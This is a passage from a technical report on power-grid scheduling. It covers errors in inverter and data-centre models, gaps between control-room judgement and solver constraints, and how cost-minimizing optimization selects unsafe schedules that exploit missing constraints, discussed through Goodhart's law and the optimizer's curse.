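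The breakers worked correctly and no plant was faulty in the usual sense. The same voltage dip reached plants with the same settings, so the ten trips were not independent. An inverter can also cause a loss of generation without disconnecting, if it stops its current during the dip and returns to full output too slowly.

Engineers derive the solver's flow caps, reserve requirements and minimum numbers of units from simulations that use plant models, so an error in a plant model can make those limits too loose.

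Conventional generators were easier to model than inverters. *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from the regional reliability organization MRO, explains that the generators' heavy rotors respond predictably and follow well-established principles. An inverter's response depends largely on its software. Manufacturers often lacked adequate specifications for how inverters should behave within the wider grid, and the models did not reflect their actual behavior.

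### NERC's evidence on inverter-based plants

NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which wind, solar or other inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output. The losses totalled nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of which occurred between 2020 and 2024. NERC points out that the number of such plants grew as the losses increased, so the increase does not show that the models had become worse.

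NERC's May 2025 alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, puts the total at more than 15,000 MW and states that planning studies had not predicted these events. NERC also could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies. This is stronger evidence of a modelling problem than the failed predictions alone, because by then the engineers knew which fault to simulate.

To find out how common the problem was, NERC had asked plant owners in June 2024 for their control settings, protection settings and model data. So few replied that it moved the deadline from September to November. Henry and Penney (2025), in *NERC Update to IBRWG*, report that the responses covered 1,601 facilities with more than 185,000 MW of capacity and equipment from 17 manufacturers. Many owners did not have the data readily available, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to complete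 the form.

NERC took the settings that the owners of 150 plants reported from the site and compared them with the plants' model files and with the models that planners use for a whole interconnected grid. The table gives the share of cases in which two sources matched.

| Setting | Site and owner's file | Site and grid-wide model | Owner's file and grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% | 84% |
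| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Frequency above which the plant responds | 40% | 33% | 70% |
| Low voltage at which ride-through control starts | 38% | 27% | 69% |
| High voltage at which ride-through control starts | 52% | 37% | 66% |

Ride-through control keeps a plant connected during a voltage disturbance and determines how much current it delivers. The low-voltage setting in the grid-wide model matched the reported site value in only 27% of cases. The grid-wide model also differed from the owner's file in 31% of cases, so some errors arise between the owner and the planner.

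These figures show that a planner cannot rely on a submitted model file to contain the settings in use. They do not prove that 73% of plants would behave differently from their models in a fault. Owners entered the site values on a form, so a typing error also counts as a mismatch, and the shares do not show how far apart the values were.

NERC also found that about 66% of the reported protection settings did not use the full capability of the inverters. A plant with such a setting disconnects sooner than its equipment requires. This is a separate problem from a wrong model, because a model can represent an overly cautious setting correctly. NERC accepts that some margin may be necessary for safety. About 20% of facilities also limited their reactive power more than necessary. In an earlier survey, NERC's *Level 2 Alert* (2023), about a quarter of the reported facilities used a ride-through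 mode that did not adequately support the grid.

The May 2025 alert lists four "essential actions". Grid companies should publish detailed performance requirements for voltage control, frequency response, ride-through and recovery after a fault. Planners should compare models with measured responses and confirm that model parameters match the settings on site before a plant enters full commercial operation. Grid companies should also review the plants already in service. Plant owners should submit accurate models, check that the installed plant matches the studied design, and report later changes.

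Companies had to respond to the alert by 18 August 2025, but they face no penalty for not carrying out the actions. This is a weakness because NERC had found that plant owners were not following its earlier voluntary recommendations.

### The data-centre event of 22 July 2026

Demand can also behave differently from its model. Power-flow studies usually treat demand as fixed during an outage, but a data centre monitors its supply voltage and may switch to batteries and backup generators within seconds. This is a sensible way for one site to protect its computers, but if many sites switch at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and the voltage rises because the lines carry less power.

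On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected from PJM's grid in northern Virginia. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that six faults occurred and all cleared properly, but customers' own protection disconnected the load, most of it on the third voltage dip. This suggests that some equipment reacted to the number of dips, which a model that treats each dip separately would miss. Another loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025.

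The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor on a 230 kV line came loose from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. This caused a short circuit between two phases. The breakers cleared it in two to three cycles, or at most 0.05 seconds.

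Breakers normally reclose after a fault because many faults are temporary. This fault persisted, so each reclosing caused another short circuit, which the protection again cleared correctly.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line opens, recloses immediately and opens again |
| 07:56:25–07:56:30 | The breakers at each end reclose and open again |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
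| 07:57:25–07:57:30 | The breakers reclose once more and then lock open |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW of load leaves; a capacitor bank disconnects |
| 07:57:54–07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect |
| 07:59:05–07:59:55 | Two shunt reactors connect |

An N-1 list covers failures such as the loss of a single 230 kV line. An ordinary N-1 check would remove the line and leave demand unchanged. When the line was actually lost, demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and the flow to neighbouring grids rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. The flow formula was therefore missing a term of thousands of megawatts.

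PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage that followed the first, but this isn't certain, because the second wave also came 10 to 15 seconds after the breakers had reclosed onto the fault. The timing is also unclear, because PJM's data show a drop of nearly 3,800 MW by 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave.

The grid withstood the loss. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors detected the disturbance as far away as Chicago and that some customers in Virginia noticed flickering lights.

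The next loss could be larger. Wharton's presentation lists maximum loads of 4,248 and 2,186 MW for the two areas where the data centres disconnected, although these peaks may not coincide. In September, a PJM executive called this type of operation "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

### The May 2026 alert on computational loads

In April, before the July event, NERC (2026) stated that planning studies had not predicted the earlier load losses. MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* relays further findings, including that models are inadequate and that there are few recordings of how large loads behave during disturbances.

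NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (4 May 2026) sets out seven actions for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar sites.

| Action | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models | Planners | Collect data on computers, cooling, protection, backup power and reconnection |
| 2. Studies | Planners | Find stability limits and add faults that could disconnect many sites to the contingency list |
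| 3. Changes | Planners | Review studies when a site grows, changes its settings or takes on a different use |
| 4. Commissioning | Transmission owners | Test the finished site and validate its model |
| 5. Protection | Planners and transmission owners | Prevent loss of load after normally cleared faults |
| 6. Recording | Transmission owners | Install fault recorders or obtain access to existing ones |
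| 7. Communication | Grid operators | Set up direct contact with the sites and issue instructions when needed |

The action on protection does not count "customer-initiated" load reductions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) uses the same term for the reductions that prompted the alert. Read literally, the target may therefore exclude transfers to backup power like those in Virginia. However, NERC does ask planners in the alert to include such transfers in their studies, and transmission owners to work with customers on staying connected.

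Like the 2025 alert, this one is voluntary, although the July update says companies "must implement" the actions. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August 2026. By early December, NERC had apparently not published the results, so the number of companies that have adopted the actions is not public. The July event does not show whether the actions work, because it happened before the reporting deadline.

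On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by the end of the year. The proposed standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC's draft criteria in May had set the threshold at 20 MW and 60 kV. Smaller sites can react to the same voltage dip, so planners will still need to estimate their combined response.

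*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM filed separate proposals with FERC in November. NERC's first set of rules covers connection requirements and model data but no minimum ride-through performance, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027. PJM's proposal would require large loads to stay connected during normally cleared faults. With better data, a study can predict that a site will disconnect, while a ride-through rule changes what the site does.

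### What validation against a recorded disturbance establishes

Engineers can validate a plant model by feeding it the voltage and frequency recorded at the plant during a disturbance and comparing the simulated active and reactive power with the recorded values. A clear mismatch means that the model, its settings or the recording is wrong.

A match is weaker evidence. In the example of the ten solar plants, the model disconnects them when the voltage falls below 0.5, but the real inverters disconnect below 0.7. If the voltage dips to 0.8, both stay connected, and the recording agrees with the model. Only a dip below 0.7 reveals the error, and it also disconnects the plants. A match therefore supports the model for disturbances similar to the recorded one, with the same settings and similar output, but it does not validate a threshold that the voltage never reached.

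Comparing only a region's total is even less informative, because errors can cancel out. A simulation may show the right number of megawatts lost but attribute them to the wrong plants.

Many grid studies use phasor models, which describe voltage and current by magnitude and angle. Electromagnetic transient models simulate the waveform and can represent controls that react within a fraction of a cycle. A phasor model may match the slow recovery of a plant but miss the brief spike that makes another plant trip. NERC therefore wants manufacturers to compare the two types of model with each other and with measurements from real equipment.

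Factory tests can include deeper voltage dips than an operator would cause on a live grid, but they validate the product, not the settings on site. Engineers still have to confirm that the site settings match those tested. Tests at the site check the installed settings, but with shallower dips. For data centres, NERC suggests raising and lowering the voltage by at least 10% where possible. A nearby short circuit can cause a much deeper dip, so a site that passes a 10% test may still disconnect during a fault.

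Even a well-validated model becomes outdated when the equipment changes. The 2025 alert warns that a firmware update can reset control parameters to their factory defaults, and asks owners to check and report changes before making them. Data centres can change even more, because they may add load, alter their backup systems or switch from cryptocurrency mining to training AI models.

If 5% of plants change an important setting each year and nobody updates their models, about 23% of the models will be outdated after five years, assuming that every model is correct at the start and the changes are independent. The original validation reports will still describe the tests accurately, but new simulations will use settings that some plants no longer have.

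## Operator knowledge missing from the constraints

Control-room staff sometimes know that a schedule will cause trouble even though it passes every check. They may remember that a certain gas turbine often fails to start on cold mornings, or that a town's voltage sags when its power station is off. Unless this information is in the constraints or the data, staff have to correct the schedule by hand. The records of their corrections give some idea of what the constraints lack.

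### Rules that staff could write down

The examples in this table are hypothetical. Each has one part that an engineer could turn into a constraint and another that is harder to state in advance.

| What staff know | Possible constraint | Remaining judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A unit fails one start in five | Schedule backup whenever the unit has to start | Whether last week's repair cured the fault |
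| A town needs its local unit for voltage | Keep the unit on when the town's demand exceeds a set level | Whether that level still holds with a nearby line out |
| A plant is short of gas, or one crew serves three stations | Cap the day's fuel use, or allow one start at a time | Whether a late delivery will arrive |
| A temporary operating guide limits a flow during repairs | Add the limit for the dates of the work | What to do if the repairs overrun |
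| The solar forecast is too high on foggy mornings | Lower the forecast on those mornings | Whether today's fog will lift early |

Some of these rules are easy to add. The fuel limit needs one more constraint in the unit-commitment problem, $\sum_t h_g\,y_{gt} \le F_g$, where $h_g$ is the fuel that generator $g$ burns per megawatt-hour and $F_g$ is the fuel available that day. The unreliable unit needs more care. If it can produce 200 MW and fails one start in five, its average contribution is 160 MW, but a schedule that counts on 160 MW is short by the full 160 MW whenever the start fails.

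California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by the grid operator's own market monitors, notes that operators dispatch some units in the Sacramento Delta by hand because the market software lacks the environmental limits on them. The software also has trouble with pumped-storage plants because it does not represent all of their operating characteristics.

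Operators' judgements are harder to encode. Krentsel and colleagues trace gaps in requirements to omission, ambiguity, conflict and change, and adding a constraint fixes only omissions. It doesn't settle how much voltage support is enough, or whether voltage support or the line limit takes priority when a unit that supports the voltage also overloads a line.

### How operators correct a schedule

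The most visible correction operators make is to switch on a unit that the market did not select. FERC's *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2018) requires US market operators to report these operator-initiated commitments every month. The order covers any commitment, manual or automated, made after the day-ahead market for a reason other than minimizing production cost. Each entry must give the unit's size, zone, start time and reason for commitment, with separate categories for at least system-wide capacity, network constraints and voltage support.

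If the market price does not cover such a unit's costs, the market operator pays the difference, which the industry calls uplift.

California's operators use the term exceptional dispatch for commitments and output instructions that they issue because the market solution may not deal with a reliability problem. They also adjust the load forecast. An operator who expects solar output to fall faster than predicted can tell the software that demand will be 1,000 MW higher than forecast. The software then schedules another 1,000 MW, which serves as a reserve although no reserve constraint asked for it. Operators can also block an instruction before it reaches the power station. California ISO gives these figures:

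| Correction in the California ISO area | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional dispatch, share of load | 0.34% | 0.41% |
| Excess cost of exceptional dispatch | $8.7 million | $8.4 million |
| Largest average evening load adjustment, 15-minute market | about 1,800 MW | about 1,400 MW |
| Largest average morning load adjustment, 15-minute market | about 70 MW | about 770 MW |
| Shut-downs as a share of blocked commitment instructions | 76% | 63% |

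About 59% of the exceptional dispatch energy in 2025 came from units running at minimum output after operators had switched them on. The largest volumes came in the second and third quarters, mostly for voltage support. The day-ahead model does not directly include some of the requirements that led operators to switch these units on.

MISO has a separate category for units that it commits for voltage and local reliability. The *IMM Quarterly Report* from Potomac Economics, MISO's independent market monitor, puts uplift for these units in spring 2025 at $6.30 million in the day-ahead market and $0.23 million in real time (Milton, 2025). For the fall, the figures are $4.25 million and $0.42 million (Milton, 2026). These units accounted for 53% of all day-ahead uplift in the spring and 44% in the fall.

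When operators use a flow cap as a proxy for a voltage need, the cap makes the market select the local unit, so the selection does not appear in the record of out-of-market actions.

### Why these figures do not measure the missing constraints

A unit commitment for voltage support is good evidence that the market model is missing something, because a complete model would have selected the unit or shown that the town did not need it. The totals are less informative.

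Operators make some corrections for reasons unrelated to missing constraints. In California, exceptional dispatch above minimum output rose by about 145% in 2025. Operators' main reason for dispatching the portion that cost more than the market price was unit testing, largely of new plants not yet in commercial operation. In the last quarter, the SunZia wind project accounted for over 60% of the exceptional dispatch energy that would probably have cleared the market without an instruction.

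The blocked shut-downs are also weaker evidence of missing constraints than they seem. Nearly two thirds of the commitment instructions that Californian operators blocked would have switched a unit off, as one would expect if the software's constraints left out the reason the unit was needed. But the reasons California ISO lists for blocking are bad measurements, software limitations and faults in information systems. It does not report how many instructions were blocked for each reason, so voltage may have played little part.

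FERC also declined to require reports on load adjustments, and its official definition excludes commitments in the day-ahead market. MISO paid $11.2 million for voltage and local reliability in the two seasons, and 94% of that was day-ahead uplift, so the mandatory report can omit most of the commitments behind these payments.

The cost of the corrections also does not track their number or size. In California, exceptional dispatch energy rose by about 15% in 2025 while its excess cost fell by about 4%. Uplift covers only the costs that the market price does not, so it depends on fuel and electricity prices. It also depends on how carefully operators choose units. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2025* (2025) credits improvements in MISO's out-of-market commitment process with keeping uplift very low.

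The most serious omission is a hazard that nobody in the control room knows about. Operators don't correct for it, so it doesn't appear in any of these totals. A year with few corrections may mean that the constraints are nearly complete, or that staff have stopped looking for missing ones.

### A unit that operators always keep on

Suppose a town draws 130 MW at unity power factor over two identical lines. Each line has a reactance of 0.4 per unit on a 100 MW base and can carry 150 MW. An old gas plant in the town can run at 30 MW or more and costs \$90 per megawatt-hour, while power from the main grid costs \$40. Operators always keep the plant on, but no constraint requires it.

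The solver switches the plant off and saves 30 MW × \$50, or \$1,500 an hour. Each line now carries 65 MW. If one fails, the other carries 130 MW, still under its limit, so the schedule passes the N-1 check under the DC model. A full AC calculation with both lines in service also shows no violation, because the town's voltage is 0.963 per unit and the lower limit is 0.95.

Losing either line leaves the two-bus grid from the discussion of the DC model, which has no AC solution for loads above 1.25. The town's demand is 1.3, so its voltage collapses.

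With the plant running at 30 MW, the remaining line has to deliver only 100 MW. The plant can hold the town's voltage at 1.0 by producing about 21 Mvar of reactive power. The operators were right to keep the plant on, although they may never have done this calculation and may only remember a bad evening years ago or have learned the habit from a colleague.

Engineers could replace the habit with the 74 MW cap from the two-bus grid, applied to the total flow into the town. The cap would prevent the false acceptance by forcing the solver to start the plant. But a fixed cap doesn't account for the voltage support from the running plant, so it would falsely reject running the plant at 30 MW and require 56 MW, which costs an extra \$1,300 an hour.

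A rule that switches the plant on whenever the town's demand exceeds 74 MW fits better. But someone can write that rule only after noticing that the plant runs for a reason.

### When automation shortens or removes the review

At present, this often happens when someone looks at the schedule and asks why the plant is off. According to FERC, PJM said it had no automated commitments and that its software only made suggestions, which operators analysed further before committing any unit.

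Automation can weaken this step without removing it. An engineer with half an hour to review 50 changed commitments has 36 seconds for each. If the software delivers a new schedule every five minutes and the engineer has to approve it in that time, this falls to six seconds, which may be enough to spot an absurd value but not to remember the town's voltage.

Automatic plausibility checks have the same weakness. California's market software can block its own results when they cross a threshold, for example if load appears to drop by half in one interval. But a schedule that switches off one expensive gas plant would not trigger such a check.

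The harm could take a long time to appear. Suppose the solver switches the plant off on 30 high-demand days a year, and each of the two lines fails once in five years, independently of demand. Without a review, the town loses power because of this omission about once in 30 years. If a reviewer catches the error 95% of the time, that falls to about once in 600 years. Removing the review makes such a blackout 20 times as likely, yet a ten-year trial without it would have roughly a 70% chance of seeing none. Costs and out-of-market commitments would also fall during the trial, and managers could easily read both changes as improvements.

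Decision-support tools keep a person in the process and give them better information. According to EPRI, the usual tools recalculate the effects of possible failures every five or ten minutes, or when an operator or an event triggers them. Operators can change the grid faster than that. On the morning of the 2025 blackout, staff in Spain carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. When several such actions fall between two calculations, the latest results no longer match the grid. EPRI found no account of which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed, so the blackout is not evidence that they failed.

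The French grid operator RTE has studied how software could share work with a human operator. In its competition series Learning to Run a Power Network, AI agents control a simulated grid. The 2021 edition let an agent send the operator an alarm when it had little confidence in its actions. Each alarm drew on a limited budget representing the operator's attention, so an agent could not raise alarms all the time.

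This is a sensible way to ration a person's time, but it directs attention to difficulties the agent can recognize. The competition judged alarms by whether they preceded a failure in the simulation. If the simulation contained the town's two lines but not its voltage problem, switching the plant off would cause no simulated failure, and an agent would have no reason to raise an alarm. To catch such an omission, an operator also has to check some schedules for which the agent raised no alarm.

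### When the operators are wrong

Human review has a mixed record. ACORE's *Clean Energy Associations Comments on Energy Ancillary Service Markets* (2023), a filing by renewable-energy trade groups, quotes MISO's market monitor as finding that most out-of-market commitments in 2021 "were not ultimately needed". The monitor added that the excess commitments lowered real-time prices and discouraged imports. The trade groups have an interest in this criticism, but the monitor made the finding. It relies partly on hindsight, since a backup unit that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been a reasonable precaution. In its staff paper, FERC likewise cautions that calling a commitment operator-initiated does not imply that it was inappropriate.

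In fall 2025, MISO's real-time uplift more than doubled from a year earlier, to $10.1 million. Milton attributes more than half to a single slow-starting unit in the south, which MISO committed repeatedly because a study of a transmission outage indicated it was needed. She suggests checking the study's results against actual operation. The unit may have been necessary, but committing it repeatedly does not test whether the study was right.

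Operators can show both good and bad judgement in the same event. On 16 September 2025, the loss of a 500 kV element overloaded two constraints in MISO's southern region. Operators started 700 MW of generation, ordered two units into their emergency ranges and manually set the output of a nuclear unit and three other large units. Milton considers their speed essential to avoiding power cuts. But the manual instructions stayed in force long after the line returned, leading to about $800,000 in compensation payments.

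Operators may also pursue goals other than reliability. On 10 March 2025, MISO's dispatch ran out of generation that could increase its output fast enough. Load adjustments that matched conditions would have put the price at \$3,500 per megawatt-hour for 20 minutes. MISO's staff chose lower adjustments, which removed the shortage from the prices and had a market impact of \$71 million. Milton reports that MISO agrees the adjustments were not ideal, and that the new procedures should keep staff from choosing adjustments for their effect on prices. A researcher would have been wrong to treat the staff's adjustments as expert knowledge about demand.

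Reviewers also miss errors. In the fall of 2025, a software fault gave MISO's market the wrong limits on eight days. During one hour on 9 October, the fault cut wind output by 6 GW. At Ernestinovo in 2021, the dispatchers could see the coupler's current on their screens but mistakenly judged it safe.

A written rule has an advantage here because it applies equally no matter who is on duty. A constraint requiring a minimum number of voltage-controlling units in south-western Spain would at least have flagged the unit that was not replaced before the 2025 blackout.

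But a rule based on operators' usual practice can do harm on some days. On 25 May 2025, after a 500 kV line and several power stations had failed, MISO cut off 600 MW of demand in and around New Orleans. A generator that MISO had committed that day for voltage and local reliability added to the flow on the critical constraint. Milton concludes that MISO probably should have cancelled the generator's start, and recommends a process for doing so. A hard constraint that the generator must always run would have prevented the cancellation.

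A rule can also stay in force after the reason for it has passed. Some transmission owners in MISO's northern region do not switch from summer to winter line ratings until 1 December, although lines can carry more power in cold weather. Between 1 October and 1 December 2025, one constraint with a summer rating caused $63 million of congestion. Milton estimates that an earlier switch would have eliminated nearly all of it.

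The same could happen with the town's gas plant. If engineers simply encode what operators do, the plant will run on nights when demand is 60 MW and the town could lose a line safely without it. If the utility later builds a third identical line, the voltage after losing one line will be 0.963 even at 130 MW with the plant off. The town will no longer need the plant for this purpose, but a solver with the old rule will keep it running for an extra \$36,000 a day.

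## How optimization selects schedules that exploit missing constraints

In the example of the town's gas plant, the solver switched off the one unit that prevented a voltage collapse. It did so because the plant was expensive and no constraint covered the voltage support it provided.

A check with a missing constraint accepts some unsafe schedules. How often one of them reaches the grid depends on how the proposer selects among the accepted schedules, and a solver selects the cheapest. Because safety measures such as extra units, reserves or reactive power often cost money, the cheapest accepted schedule is more likely than a typical one to lack those the check does not require.

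### Why the cheapest schedule lies at a limit

In a linear problem such as DC-OPF with fixed prices, the constraints enclose a region with flat sides. The solver can reduce the cost from any point inside this region by shifting to cheaper generation, so the minimum lies on the boundary, usually at a corner where several constraints hold exactly. If an engineer removes one of these constraints, the solution moves further toward cheaper generation until it reaches another constraint.

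Suppose a town draws 200 MW at unity power factor. Remote power costs \$40 per megawatt-hour and arrives over the lossless line from the two-bus grid, which has a reactance of 0.4 per unit and a rating of 150 MW. A local plant costs \$90 per megawatt-hour and produces only active power. Imports above 74 MW pull the town's voltage below 0.95 per unit, and imports above 125 MW have no AC solution. The solver's constraints include the line's rating but not voltage limits.

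The solver imports 150 MW because each megawatt it shifts away from the local plant saves \$50 an hour. A proposer that chose the import at random between 0 and 150 MW would break the voltage limit about half the time and exceed the AC maximum one time in six, whereas the solver exceeds that maximum every time. Only the conductor's rating, which has nothing to do with voltage, stops the import from growing further.

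The solver would import 150 MW whenever local power cost more than remote power, even if the difference were only \$1. If local power were cheaper, the solver would import nothing, and the missing voltage limit would do no harm.

Boateng and colleagues note that DC-OPF solutions are usually extreme points of the operating region, so the DC model's accuracy at these points may differ from its accuracy over the whole region. They criticize earlier research for testing the model over a range of power injections instead of at the optimizer's solutions. In the town, a test with random imports would find that the DC model misses no voltage violation in half of the cases, but this average doesn't show whether the model misses one at the import the solver chooses.

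### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when policymakers try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it to collapse. For a grid, the goal is a cheap, safe schedule, and the proxy is a cheap schedule that passes the check.

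| Variant | How the proxy fails | Possible example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors | The solver relies on a plant because the data file overstates its capability |
| Extremal | Selection leads to conditions in which the usual relationship no longer holds | Imports grow beyond the range in which the DC model is accurate |
| Causal | An intervention changes the relationship | An operator opens a line, and a flow cap calculated for the intact network no longer fits |
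| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own goals | A plant owner overstates a ramp rate to earn reserve payments |

Only the adversarial variant needs an agent with its own aims. It can occur in electricity markets because plant owners have their own aims and supply the prices and much of the data. The regressional and extremal variants need only selection, which any least-cost solver provides, so a solver can choose an unsafe schedule that passes an incomplete check even if everyone is honest. The causal variant needs someone to act on the system, as operators do when they carry out a schedule.

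Manheim and Garrabrant describe two kinds of extremal effect. In one, model insufficiency, a simplified formula works under ordinary conditions because the terms it omits are small. The DC model, for example, omits reactive power. The reactive power that a line consumes grows with the square of the current, so in the two-bus grid it more than quadruples when the load rises from 0.7 to 1.2. A cost-minimizing solver tends to schedule heavy flows from cheap regions, and the omitted term is large when flows are heavy.

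The other kind is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs above and below a threshold. For example, because the solar plants disconnect below 0.7 per unit, a small extra drop in voltage turns a harmless dip into a loss of 1,500 MW. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, notes that such sharp changes make extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

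Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant with a planner who uses a wind-speed model to decide where to build windmills. Building many of them in one area slows the wind and invalidates the model. Similarly, capacitor banks make a healthy voltage reading a less reliable sign that the grid is far from voltage collapse.

### The optimizer's curse

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described a precise version of the regressional variant in decision theory, the optimizer's curse. People who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

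Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. The option with the highest estimate is $i^*$, and the option that is truly best is $i'$. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'} .$$

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds $v_{i'}$, and the right one because no estimate exceeds $\tilde v_{i^*}$. The last expression is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased, so the first expression, the disappointment, is at least zero on average.

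If all options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Suppose ten plants can each provide 100 MW of reserve, and the errors in their listed figures have a standard deviation of 10 MW. The highest listed figure will be about 115 MW on average, so a schedule that relies on it will be about 15 MW short, even though the data are right on average.

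The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but not as small as Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as in the original paper. It falls to 0.07 when the true values are three standard deviations apart.

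Positively correlated errors also reduce the effect, because the solver can select only for errors that differ between schedules. All candidate schedules for a given day use the same demand forecast, so an error in the forecast distorts them in similar ways and gives little advantage to any one of them.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the decision-maker combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls unusually good estimates back towards that expectation. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker needs a source for the necessary probabilities. Engineers might estimate them for ramp rates or reserve capability from past test results, but they can't do so for a hazard that nobody has identified, because there is no estimate to correct.

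A missing constraint also differs from the optimizer's curse in that the solver's cost estimate may be exactly right. The problem lies in the safety margin, which the solver does not calculate, and the danger depends on how this margin varies with cost.

### How the unsafe share grows with the search

To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose accepted schedules differ in their cost saving and in a safety margin that the check does not cover. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for the saving and 2 for the margin. A schedule is unsafe if its margin is below zero, so a randomly chosen accepted schedule has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe.

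The correlation between saving and margin is $\rho$. At $\rho = -0.5$, cheaper schedules tend to have smaller margins. For a schedule with saving $s$, the margin has a mean of $2 + \rho s$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If a proposer draws $n$ accepted schedules and submits the cheapest, the probability that it is unsafe is approximately

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{2 + \rho\, s_n}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

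where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ savings. It is 1.54 for 10 schedules, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Correlation of saving and margin | Random schedule | Cheapest of 10 | Cheapest of 100 | Cheapest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.3% | about 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| −0.2 | 2.3% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
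| −0.5 | 2.3% | 8% | 19% | 33% |

The check is the same in every cell of this table, and 2.3% of the schedules it accepts are unsafe. An engineer who tested random accepted schedules would find 2.3% unsafe and might consider the check good enough. But at a correlation of −0.5, a proposer that submits the cheapest of 1,000 accepted schedules would submit an unsafe one about a third of the time.

The formula behind these figures uses the average of the largest saving and ignores its spread. Including the spread raises the 8% in the bottom row to about 9% and the 19% to about 20%. The calculation also assumes normal distributions and a constant correlation. These assumptions matter most for extreme savings, where an operator would have the least data. Candidates are treated as independent draws, but a real solver rules out huge numbers of related schedules at once, so there is no obvious value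 of $n$ for it. The table therefore illustrates the direction of the effect and is not an estimate for any real grid.

### Artificial losses in a storage-planning study

One real example comes from optimization without a learned model. In *Enhancing Power Systems Transmission Adequacy via Optimal BESS Siting and Sizing*, Larroux, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) calculated where to install batteries on a 118-bus test grid, and how large to make them, so that voltages and currents would stay within limits in every hour of a year. The problem was intractable with the full AC equations, so they used a second-order cone relaxation.

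In the AC model, a line with reactance $X$ that carries active power $p$ and reactive power $q$ at voltage $v$ consumes a fixed amount of reactive power. The relaxation replaces this equation with an inequality:

$$q_{\text{loss}} \;\ge\; X\,\frac{p^2+q^2}{v^2} .$$

The solution can therefore include artificial losses that no real line would have. These losses can be useful in the optimization. For example, a line that consumes extra reactive power helps lower a voltage that is too high.

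Larroux and colleagues discouraged artificial losses by adding a penalty for them. With a penalty proportional to the losses, the excess was only on the order of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ per unit, but it tended to collect on the few lines where additional losses were penalized least. This can make the voltage angles around a closed loop of lines inconsistent. When they put the solution's voltages and angles into the AC equations, power did not balance at the buses. A penalty based on the square of the losses spread the excess over more lines, but the largest mismatch remained around 0.1 per unit, or 10 MW on the study's base.

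Another step in their method tests whether a proposed set of batteries is large enough. This step's objective counts only the missing battery capacity, so artificial losses add nothing to it. Larroux and colleagues explain that these losses may then absorb part of a shortage, which is therefore not counted as missing capacity. The method still converges, but it may need more rounds.

The artificial losses explain only part of the mismatch. The relaxation also simplifies the relationship between angles and power flow, and in related work the researchers found AC violations even when the total excess was numerically zero. The study is good evidence that the solver places an error where it least worsens the objective, but it doesn't isolate how much harm this does. The researchers corrected the mismatch with a final AC power-flow calculation, which starts from the relaxed solution and takes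 about 0.09 seconds for each hour of the year.

### Lines that seem worth switching off

Operators can sometimes reduce generation costs by taking a transmission line out of service. Power divides among parallel paths according to their reactance, so a low-capacity line can limit the flow on a higher-capacity line parallel to it. Choosing the best lines to take out of service is called optimal transmission switching.

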